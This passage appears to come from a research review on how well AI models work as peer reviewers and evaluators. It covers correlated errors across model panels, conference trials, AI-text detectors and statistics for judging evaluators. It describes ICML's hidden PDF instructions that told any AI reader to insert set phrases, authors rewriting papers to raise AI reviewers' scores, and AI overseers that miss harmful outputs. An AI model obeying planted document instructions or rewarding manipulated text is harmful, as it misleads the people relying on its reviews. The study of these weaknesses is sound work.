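Mueller and co-authors found that the pooled reviews of eight models still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. By comparison, Liu and colleagues found that a second human committee missed about 66% of a given reviewer's points. The two studies may have counted matches differently, but the models' omissions alone don't show that eight models cover less than another set of people would. Some of the human reviewers' points that the models missed may also have been wrong. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026),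 the main measure gave the models no credit for problems that only they had raised.

Discussion, in which the models read each other's reviews, moved their ratings closer together but did not make them more consistent with the human ratings, much as the NIH panels converged on different views. The shared errors also persisted through the authors' replies and the final decision.

In a separate experiment, nine AI models took the area chair's role. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Some of that difference is expected, because the conference used those same human reviews to make its decisions.

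Mueller and co-authors tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses that the models had missed, and discouraging them from conforming. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a similar example from medicine, an evaluation of a system that advises doctors treating children. Panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did. The paper also points out that the common arrangement where a first judge passes difficult cases to a second judge or a clinician fails when the first judge is confidently wrong, because it won't recognise the case as difficult.

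Human reviewers can lose their independence in the same way. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who privately consult similar models will also make correlated errors. Voss cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, about a fifth of papers would have received at least two of them.

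### Reviews that make the same criticisms

Reviewers can give the same score by coincidence, so shared criticisms are a more direct sign that they judge papers similarly. In the study where 45 scientists rated reviews of *Nature*-family papers, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared human and AI-written reviews from ICLR 2026 and found what they call a "hivemind effect". AI reviews were too alike, both for the same paper and across different papers. The similarity across papers is more worrying because it may reflect the model's habits more than the papers, whereas two reviewers who notice the same broken proof should write similar things about it. Common faults could explain some of the similarity across papers, since many machine-learning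 papers have weak baselines or too few experiments.

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not use current AI systems to write reviews. One of their reasons is that authors can raise AI reviewers' scores by having a language model rewrite the paper. A panel of AI reviewers offers little protection against this if they all give higher scores to the same kind of writing.

Similar reviews are also less useful to the area chair. Five reviews that raise the same four problems take longer to read than one and add little information. Human reviewers criticize different things, which makes their scores noisy but covers more of the paper.

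### Whether agreement means that the models are right

Models may agree because they are all correct. Guo describes a prize-winning ICML 2026 paper in which four models found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section. An organiser would want every reviewer to find it. Despite finding the same problem, the models gave the paper different ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 2.

This objection is hard to answer with conference data because Mueller and co-authors measured errors as departures from human judgments. If eight models notice a flaw that the human reviewers missed and all give the paper a low score, their scores count as eight matching errors. King and Worthington's results make this a serious possibility for at least some papers.

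Questions with established answers avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg et al., 2025) examined over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Replacing a panel's members with more accurate models should therefore reduce errors, but the remaining errors may overlap even more.

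Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for everyone. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found that the typical agreement between models fell from 0.498 to a residual correlation of −0.018 after an adjustment for item difficulty. In a new test with ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained. Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the real panel and an independent one on each of the sentence and explanation tasks.

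The two studies define difficulty differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Kohli treated an item as difficult if people disagreed about it, while Zinner used a statistical model to infer difficulty from which language models answered each item correctly. If people find a question easy but nearly every model gets it wrong, it would count as difficult under Zinner's definition and as a shared error under Kohli's. This distinction matters for explaining why models fail together, but it doesn't affect whether to trust their average, which is wrong either way.

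A panel can still be reliable for some purposes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people score legal reasoning about human rights cases. The AI judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, and their scores for individual cases shared a pattern that differed from the human one. But they ranked the three experimental settings in the same order as the people did. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may therefore be able to use a less reliable panel than a conference that has to decide on each paper.

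Pooling also works better for finding errors than for averaging scores. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together caught 93. A pooled list keeps an error that only one reviewer noticed, which an average score can hide. False alarms accumulate too, so someone has to check the list. If five models each wrongly flag 10% of sound papers, and do so independently, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of sound papers will get at least one false flag.

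### Choosing the runs and models

An organiser can start by running each candidate model ten times on about 50 papers. Each run needs a new session, as in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, so that the model doesn't rank the paper against others it has just read. If scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *m* runs has a standard error of *s* / √*m*. The steadiest model in *Style over Substance?* has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so averaging four runs gives a standard error of 0.25 points. The least steady, at 1.24, would need about 25 runs to match that. Extra runs are most useful for papers near the cutoff, where a small change in score can alter the decision.

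Repeating a model's review soon adds little, because every run shares the model's mistakes. Suppose the misjudgments of papers that persist across a model's runs have a variance of 1, and variation between runs adds 0.25. The errors of two runs then correlate at 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Four runs give as much information as 1.18 reviews with independent errors, and ten give as much as 1.22. Three to five runs would therefore be enough for a model like this, and any further money is better spent on a second model.

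The second model should make different errors from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. If two models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.6, their average has an error variance of (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80. Replacing the second model with one that has an error variance of 1.3 but a correlation of 0.2 lowers this to (1 + 1.3 + 2 × 0.2 × √1.3) / 4 = 0.69. Knowing who developed the models is a poor guide to how strongly their errors correlate, so the organiser has to measure the correlation.

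Known-answer tests are the easiest way to measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated. The organiser records a 1 each time a model gets an item wrong and a 0 otherwise, correlates these results for every pair of models, and puts the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of reviewers. Kohli's estimates stabilised once the test had about 200 items. The test should include sound papers as well as flawed ones, so that it also picks up shared false alarms.

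Human scores are harder to use, because their noise can look like shared error. Suppose two models make unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and the organiser measures both against a human average whose noise has a variance of 0.5. That noise enters both sets of errors, which then correlate at 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 even though the models have nothing in common. The solution is to measure each model against a different human reviewer. If A and B are the models' scores and H₁ and H₂ are two reviewers' scores, all adjusted to the same average and spread, then

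*r* = cov(A − H₁, B − H₂) / √(cov(A − H₁, A − H₂) × cov(B − H₁, B − H₂))

where cov is the covariance. The reviewers' independent noise cancels out, provided the scores come from before the discussion. Because single reviewers are so noisy, this method needs many more papers than a known-answer test, probably a thousand or more. It also counts any bias that the reviewers share as correct.

The organiser can then compare the panel with its best member on a new set of items with known answers, and keep the panel only if it does better. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. For a panel of five, that happens when *r* is above 0.25, which was true in all four of Kohli's tests.

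Many systems send a case to a person only when the models disagree, so nobody reviews the errors that all the models share. People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, the true error rate among unanimous verdicts could still be as high as 5%, so an organiser who needs more certainty has to check more. The organiser also needs to keep every model on the panel at a fixed version, and to repeat these measurements before replacing any model.

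## Trying the evaluator inside a human review process

An AI reviewer that does well on past papers may still add little to a conference, because people decide what to do with its reviews. Suppose human reviewers find the flaw in 30% of seriously flawed papers, an AI finds it in 60%, and their chances of finding it are independent. With the same AI, the share of flawed papers the conference catches depends on how the reviewers use it. If they read as carefully as before and check every warning from the AI, the conference catches 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72%. If they ignore the AI, the conference catches 30%. If they skim the papers and rely on the AI alone, the conference catches 60%.

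Tests on past papers can't show which of these will happen. King and Worthington compared finished reviews that weren't being used to make a decision. Mueller and co-authors simulated the discussion and the final decision, but with AI models as the reviewers and area chairs. Four conferences have tried AI during live reviewing, each in a different way.

### ICLR 2025: AI comments on human reviews

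At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews, not papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, to look for vague criticisms, questions the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after submitting a review, the reviewer received private, optional suggestions for improving it. The system was not given the reviewer's scores.

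The organisers randomly chose 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the chosen reviews, and most of the others needed none. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. So roughly a third of those revisions would probably have happened without the feedback.

Reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added an average of 80 words to their reviews. But these reviewers also tended to submit early, and may already have been more diligent. Comparing everyone the organisers randomly chose for feedback with everyone they didn't avoids this problem, and shows that being chosen added only about 14 words on average. That average includes people who were chosen but ignored the feedback or never received any, so it understates the effect on those who used it.

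The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. The margin of error on this 1.5-point difference is about 1.8 points, so the feedback may have had no effect on acceptances or may have raised them by up to 3 points. The trial had no separate measure of which papers deserved acceptance, so it can't show whether any such change was an improvement. The evidence that the reviews themselves improved is better. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues drew these cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received.

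Reviewers might respond differently to an AI that judges the paper. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed participants in the ICLR trial. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

### AAAI-26: an AI review for every paper

AAAI-26 gave each of its 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the organisers had first tried the system on past papers, on papers with deliberate errors and in repeated runs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed all the papers in less than a day, at under $1 each. It could run code and search the literature,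 and it criticised and revised its drafts. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. About 2,000 of these concerned AI reviews, which 53.9% of respondents found useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents rated AI reviews as better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor issues.

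Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, but that could still affect many decisions. If each of a paper's three reviewers independently had a 13.8% chance of being influenced, the AI would influence at least one of them on 1 − 0.862³ = 36% of papers. The people who chose to answer the survey may not be typical, though, and people don't always notice what changed their minds. Only 129 of the responses about AI reviews came from the senior committee members and area chairs who recommend decisions.

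The trial's main weakness was its lack of a control group. Every paper received an AI review, so nobody knows which papers AAAI would have accepted without them. Withholding the AI review from a random half of the papers would have answered that question at no extra cost. According to AAAI's announcement, the pilot also included AI summaries of reviewers' discussions for senior committee members, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the reviews.

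A follow-up study at EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, has a similar limit. UT Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a survey on how useful and accurate AI reviews are. The survey can show what people think of the reviews, but not how the reviews affect decisions.

### ICML 2026: two policies on AI use

The ICML 2026 organisers randomised the rules that reviewers had to follow. One policy banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

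Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 7,041 papers. The organisers then moved a random tenth of the remaining papers under the ban. Dudík and co-authors compared that tenth with the papers that stayed under the permissive policy.

| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
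| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policies produced almost the same decisions and scores. Acceptance rates differed by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The only clear differences were that reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

A second comparison used reviewers who were willing to work under either policy. The organisers assigned these reviewers to a policy at random, and 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group. On the same paper, reviewers under the permissive policy gave scores 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95% range from −0.067 to 0.071.

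#### How non-compliance hides an effect

The trial would measure the effect of AI use directly if everybody under the permissive policy used AI and nobody under the ban did. In the anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used it, but so did 22.5% of those under the ban. If AI use changes scores by the same amount for everyone, and the policy affects scores in no other way, then

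measured effect = effect of AI use × (share using AI when allowed − share using it when banned)

Suppose using AI raises a reviewer's score by 0.3 points. With the survey's figures, the measured difference between the two groups would be 0.3 × (0.915 − 0.225) ≈ 0.21 points. The difference shrinks because some reviewers use AI despite the ban, which raises the banned group's average, and a few reviewers who are allowed to use AI don't, which lowers the allowed group's average.

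The dilution may be much worse than the survey suggests. Dudík and co-authors also used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers. It classified 51.8% of reviews under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy. The table divides the 95% range for the score difference by each estimate of the gap in AI use.

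| Measure of AI use | Ban | Limited use allowed | Gap | Effect of AI use on scores that the trial allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reported using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 13 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |

If the survey is right, AI use has a small effect on scores, but if Pangram's figures are closer to the truth, AI could have changed scores by half a point on a six-point scale without the trial detecting it. The range of possible effects is even wider because the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points.

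Dudík and co-authors argue that the near-zero effects can't be explained simply by reviewers ignoring the policies, since the policies did change how much AI they used. That is true, but a small change in AI use produces only a small change in scores, even if AI strongly influences the people who use it. The comparison between papers is also diluted because papers under the permissive policy could have reviewers who were under the ban.

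#### Why the trial does not test AI judgment

The permissive policy didn't let reviewers delegate their judgment to AI, so this would not have been a trial of an AI evaluator even if every reviewer had complied. A reviewer who forms an opinion and then has an AI correct the grammar should give the same score as before. If reviewers followed the rules, we would therefore expect near-zero effects.

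Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one forbidden use of AI, and 14.8% had used it to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. One survey respondent admitted to sometimes having been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". But even if nobody under the other policy had used AI to identify strengths or weaknesses, the gap would be only about 15 percentage points, so the trial could detect an effect only if such use changed scores by about half a point or more.

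A conference choosing between these two policies can apply the ICML result directly, because its own reviewers will break the rules too. The result suggests that the choice will hardly affect which papers are accepted. It provides little evidence about what would happen if the conference gave area chairs an AI's verdict on every paper.

### NeurIPS 2026: three kinds of assistance

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment should show more clearly how reviewers use AI. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance. The model is built into the reviewing website, which records all the reviewer's questions and the model's answers. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing what assistance the reviewer had. NeurIPS had not published any results by early December 2026.

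Because assignment is separate for each paper, the same reviewer can work with AI on one paper and without it on another. That removes much of the variation between strict and lenient reviewers. But reviewers may carry useful habits from the guided version into their unassisted reviews, which would make the difference look smaller. The logs also can't show whether a reviewer opened a chatbot in another window during an unassisted review.

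Area chairs' assessments are also an imperfect measure of quality. Dudík and co-authors cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information. At ICML, differences in length accounted for about half of the permissive policy's small advantage in area chairs' ratings. If AI makes reviews longer, it could make them look better without making them more accurate. The NeurIPS participants and the authors whose papers they review all agreed to take part, so they may be more favourable to AI than the average reviewer or author.

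### Evidence from reviews already written

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) also studied reviewers who used AI, but on their own initiative. The researchers ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, another detector of AI text, and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. They then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, so differences in quality between papers could not affect the result. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale (95% range 0.08 to 0.19).

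To see whether this affected decisions, they paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

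The ICML trial doesn't contradict this. A difference of 0.14 on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's, which is within even the narrower range in the table above. The acceptance rates are also too uncertain to rule out an effect of the size found at ICLR.

However, the ICLR study can't show that AI caused the higher scores. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who turn to AI may be busier, less expert or more generous than others, and might have given the same scores without it. The ICML trial used randomisation to make its groups of reviewers comparable, but their AI use differed only slightly. The higher scores at ICLR are still a good reason to look for leniency in a trial.

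#### Reviewers who repeat each other

AI can also make a committee's reviewers less independent. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to list the problems raised in each review and match those that two reviewers of the same paper both raised. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

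At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, when comparing reviews from the same stage of the process. Reviews didn't get shorter, but a third reviewer added only 5.46 new problems to the first two reviewers' lists, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, ICML and some journals.

AI use probably explains part of this. At ICLR in 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To test whether similar wording made reviews easier to match, Gusev had an AI rewrite human reviews while keeping their content. This raised the overlap by less than one point, which suggests most of the gap comes from the criticisms themselves.

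Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. This could be because reviewers put an AI's ideas in their own words, but the papers or the reviewing instructions may also have changed. An area chair who sees the same criticism in two reviews therefore has less reason than before to assume two people reached it independently.

### What detectors of AI text can establish

Both of these studies depend on detectors, which are better at estimating AI use across thousands of reviews than at judging any one review. Researchers can measure false positives using reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because people must have written nearly all of them. Russo Latona and colleagues subtracted GPTZero's false-positive rate on older reviews from its result for 2024. Gusev's detector, MELD, flagged at most 0.4% of the older reviews from any one conference or journal,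 and it flagged all 5,000 AI-generated reviews.

A detector can't show what the AI contributed to a review. When Gusev had an AI polish the language of human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of them, although the criticisms were the same. Dudík and co-authors also cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified AI-polished human reviews as AI-written. ICML allowed this kind of polishing under one policy and forbade it under the other, so we can't tell from Pangram's figures how many reviewers under the permissive policy broke the rules.

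The opposite error is harder to measure. A reviewer can ask an AI for a paper's three main weaknesses and then describe them in their own words. A detector would classify the review as human-written even though the judgment came from the AI, and this case matters most for testing an AI evaluator. Changes in what reviewers criticise can reveal some of this influence without a text detector. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found growing attention to appendices, but this is evidence about reviewers as a group and can't identify who used AI.

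Even a low false-positive rate is a problem if a conference wants to punish individual reviewers. ICLR 2026 had 76,139 reviews. If people had written all of them, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would lead to about 300 false accusations. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, 2026) also found that individual AI-written reviews are hard to identify. The ICLR chairs ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, but asked them to treat a flag as only one sign of a poor review. In ICLR's retrospective, the chairs called the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect".

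ICML used a more reliable method to catch people who broke its ban. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told any AI reading it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer. They estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation across the approximately 53,000 reviews under the ban. But the method flagged only 1.5% of those reviews, far below the level of AI use in the survey. It misses anyone who removes the phrases or uses a model that ignores the instructions, so it is suitable for proving individual violations but not for estimating how common they are.

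### A rerun with three committees

None of these trials compares the decisions of a committee that uses an AI evaluator with those of a committee that doesn't. Adding a third committee to the rerun experiment would allow this comparison. Two committees would work without AI, and the third would receive the AI evaluator's score and review for every paper. Comparing the first two would show how much decisions vary without AI, and comparing the third with them would show whether adding the AI changes decisions by more than that.

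The organisers would have to decide in advance whether to test the AI as an addition to the third committee's three human reviewers or as a replacement for one of them, which would leave two reviewers plus the AI.

When three committees each accept or reject a paper, either they all agree or one stands alone. If any two human committees disagree on 25% of papers, as at NeurIPS, and the AI makes no difference, each committee will stand alone on 12.5% of papers. An AI-assisted committee that stands alone more often than the human ones is making different decisions. The quantity to measure is

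extra disagreement = average disagreement between the AI-assisted committee and each human committee − disagreement between the human committees

A paper adds 1 to this total if the AI-assisted committee stands alone, subtracts ½ if a human committee does, and otherwise adds nothing. If the AI makes no difference, the variance per paper is 0.125 × 1² + 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.1875. With *n* papers, the 95% margin of error is

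margin = 1.96 × √(0.1875 / *n*)

About 290 papers would give a margin of 5 points. But even if the AI had no effect, a sample of that size would have only an even chance of ruling out an increase in disagreement of 5 points or more, because the estimate would fall above zero half the time by chance. For an 80% chance, the organisers need about 0.1875 × (2.8 / 0.05)² = 590 papers. For the same chance of ruling out an increase of 3 points or more, they need about 1,630.

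Having two extra committees review 590 papers would add about 5% to the reviewing load of a conference the size of ICML 2026. It would also show how much higher or lower the AI-assisted committee's acceptance rate is, to within about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large shift towards leniency, but not a shift of 3 points, like the average difference in the ICLR 2024 study.

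The experiment could also measure how much people rely on the AI. The organisers would record the AI's verdict on every paper and count how often each committee reached the same one. The human committees never see that verdict, so their rate of agreement shows how often people would match it anyway. If they match it on 70% of papers and the AI-assisted committee matches it on 72%, people are mostly ignoring the AI. If the AI-assisted committee matches it on 95%, the AI is close to making the decisions itself. The most informative papers are those on which both human committees disagree with the AI, because they show whether the AI-assisted committee follows the AI when people judging without it would not.

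Extra disagreement could mean the AI-assisted committee is worse, or that it caught errors the others missed. Outside experts would need to examine the papers the committees disagreed on, without knowing which committee used AI, and check whether the criticisms behind each decision were correct. They should also check a random sample of the papers all three committees agreed on, in case every committee missed the same flaw.

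Secret AI use would be especially damaging in this design, because reviewers on the human committees who consulted similar models would make decisions closer to those of the AI-assisted committee, and the AI's effect would look smaller than it is. This dilution would hide some of the AI's benefit, but it would also make the AI look safer in a trial that looks for harm. A larger sample wouldn't correct it. The organisers could recruit reviewers who agree to work without AI, give them fewer papers so they have less reason to cheat, and use hidden instructions to catch some of those who do. An anonymous survey afterwards would give a rough idea of how much dilution remained.

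## Deciding what counts as good enough

Once the tests are done, an organiser has to decide which results would justify using the evaluator. The same AI can pass one reasonable standard and fail another. Suppose a single reviewer catches 30% of serious errors in papers, a panel of three catches 60%, and an AI catches 45%. The AI would pass if it had to match the single reviewer, but fail if it had to match the panel.

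| Standard | Share of serious errors the AI must catch | Does an AI that catches 45% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Match a typical reviewer | 30% | yes |
| Match the panel it would replace | 60% | no |
| Be no more than 5 points worse than a reviewer | 25% | yes |
| Beat reviewers on known answers | more than 30% | yes |
| Meet a fixed limit, whatever people do | 80%, for example | no |

Matching a typical reviewer is a sensible standard for an AI that replaces one reviewer, but it is too lenient for an AI that replaces the whole panel.

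Allowing a margin of 5 points lets an organisation accept a slightly worse evaluator that is faster or cheaper. But the organisation has to show that the AI falls within that margin, and a test that finds no significant difference doesn't show this. In a test on 50 papers, an AI that caught 20% of errors would not differ significantly from reviewers who caught 30%, because the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points. Measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 650 papers. An AI that really is as good as the reviewers needs about twice that many for a good chance of passing.

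If an AI evaluator beats people on cases with known answers, that is strong evidence that it is better than they are, but only at catching the kinds of error that a tester can plant or verify.

A fixed limit doesn't depend on human performance, but it can be too high for any evaluator to reach. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of AI judges that grade answers, required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus because such correlations are conventionally called "very strong". It then looked for judges whose average kappa with people was close to 0.801, the average between people. Those limits suit tasks on which people agree that closely. At ICLR 2027, where two first-round ratings correlated at 0.16, even a perfect evaluator could reach a correlation of only about 0.60 with the average of three reviewers and would fail a limit of 0.80.

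### Whether matching people is the right standard

The main argument for setting the standard at human performance is that human reviewers are the real alternative. Turner describes an essay by Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and thinks the interesting comparison is with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. Bauchner, a former editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, makes a similar point about fairness in Boston University's *artificial intelligence is the future of peer review*. He accepts that AI could be biased but questions whether it is more biased than a human reviewer. If a conference turns down an AI for catching only 45% of errors, it keeps reviewers who catch 30% and never had to pass a test.

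One objection is that a model's mistakes recur. A sound paper with unusual methods may meet a hostile reviewer at one conference and a fair one at the next, but a model that wrongly penalises those methods will do so at every conference that uses it. Using several models may not help much, because Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) worries about the effect on what researchers choose to study. King and Worthington, whose results favour AI reviews, say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to them.

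People also share mistakes, such as prestige bias, and theirs are harder to correct. Training barely improved the *BMJ* reviewers, but a developer who knows about a model's error can fix it once for everyone who uses the model. Testers have more chances to notice a mistake that a model makes thousands of times, so the objection about shared errors is strongest where nobody checks the AI's verdicts independently.

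Another objection is that a low human baseline can excuse a useless evaluator. AltRA-Test therefore requires a minimum level of human agreement. Low agreement can also make an AI look better than people when it isn't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three tests in which AI judges rated code, summaries of code, or the messages programmers write to explain changes. Some AI judges seemed to outperform people on the items people disagreed about most.

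He and colleagues then put a human rater in the AI's place and chose the items on which the other raters disagreed. On the code summaries, that person seemed to outperform the others too. The advantage came from how the items were chosen, because only the other raters had to disagree on them. Across all items, the best AI judge from each original study did worse than a human rater in its place. A claim that AI beats people on the hard cases therefore needs the same check with a person in the AI's place.

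These objections justify adding a requirement while keeping the human comparison. An AI evaluator should do at least as well as the people it replaces, and it should also reach a minimum score on items with known answers. That minimum should not fall when people do badly.

An organisation can also use an AI evaluator without replacing its human raters. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises checking an AI's agreement with people once and then relying on its ratings alone. It proposes that people keep rating a sample of items while the AI rates many more, and that statisticians use the human sample to correct the AI's ratings. The AI's ratings don't have to match people's, but they have to predict them well enough to be worth collecting. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests discarding the AI's ratings if their squared correlation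 with human ratings is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). The correction works for averages, such as those used to compare two chatbots, but it can't fix the AI's verdict on a particular paper that no person has read.

### Who answers for the decision

Good test results don't settle who is responsible when the AI is wrong. Baumann and colleagues argue that the research community needs to discuss who is accountable for an AI reviewer's failures before AI takes over reviewing, even if the AI preserves the variety of human reviews and resists manipulation.

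Human reviewers rarely answer for their mistakes either. They are usually anonymous, and Li points out that a journal can't prove a reviewer had an AI write the review, because the reviewer can claim to have used it only to polish a draft. Li would let editors discard any review they strongly suspect an AI wrote in full. The editor or area chair who relied on the reviews is therefore the person who can realistically answer for a decision, whether the reviewers were human or AI.

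That works only if the area chair can recognise a bad review and overrule it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms. An area chair who approves whatever the AI recommends is accountable in name only. Organisers can check for this by recording how often area chairs overrule the AI and whether they do so when it is wrong.

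*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person or AI that writes a criticism should not also decide how much it counts. For example, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree or disagree with it and what it missed. The area chair makes the final decision. If a criticism that influenced the decision later turns out to be unsupported, the conference keeps both the criticism and the correction on record.

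Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on one borderline paper. All four people who supervised the AI's critique found this easier than ordinary reviewing, while the area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder. A trial on one paper can show that the procedure is workable, but not that it improves decisions.

### How agreement hides the direction of errors

An evaluator may agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make mostly one kind of mistake. For example, three AI overseers might each check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are bad.

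| Overseer | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 95.0% | 0.64 |
| C | 25 | 2 | 97.3% | 0.64 |

Suppose three overseers each check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are bad. A passes everything, while B catches every bad output but also flags 50 good ones, so both are right 95% of the time. C misses 25 bad outputs and flags 2 good ones, so it is right most often, at 97.3%. Kappa is 0 for A but about 0.64 for both B and C, so it doesn't distinguish B from C. If a missed bad output does 20 times as much harm as a needless warning, B's mistakes do 50 units of harm and C's do 25 × 20 + 2 = 502.

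How likely a verdict is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are bad. Half of B's 100 warnings are correct, but if only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, B would give 57 warnings and only about 5 would be correct.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives an example from a system that advises doctors who treat children. AI judges agreed with physicians when they rated the system's answers on a graded safety scale, but when they had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

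AI reviewers can be one-sided too. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted less than 25% of submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. All six models are now old, and more recent ones can be too harsh instead, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Guo's comparison. An organiser therefore can't assume that a new model errs in the same direction as the last one.

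#### CoworkerBench

In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) found a one-sided error that did not show up in blind agreement. Their benchmark places an AI agent in a simulated organisation for a working day, with other AI models playing its colleagues. Another model, usually DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then judges the agent on a list of checks, such as not offering an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager approves it. The agent passes a run only if it passes every check.

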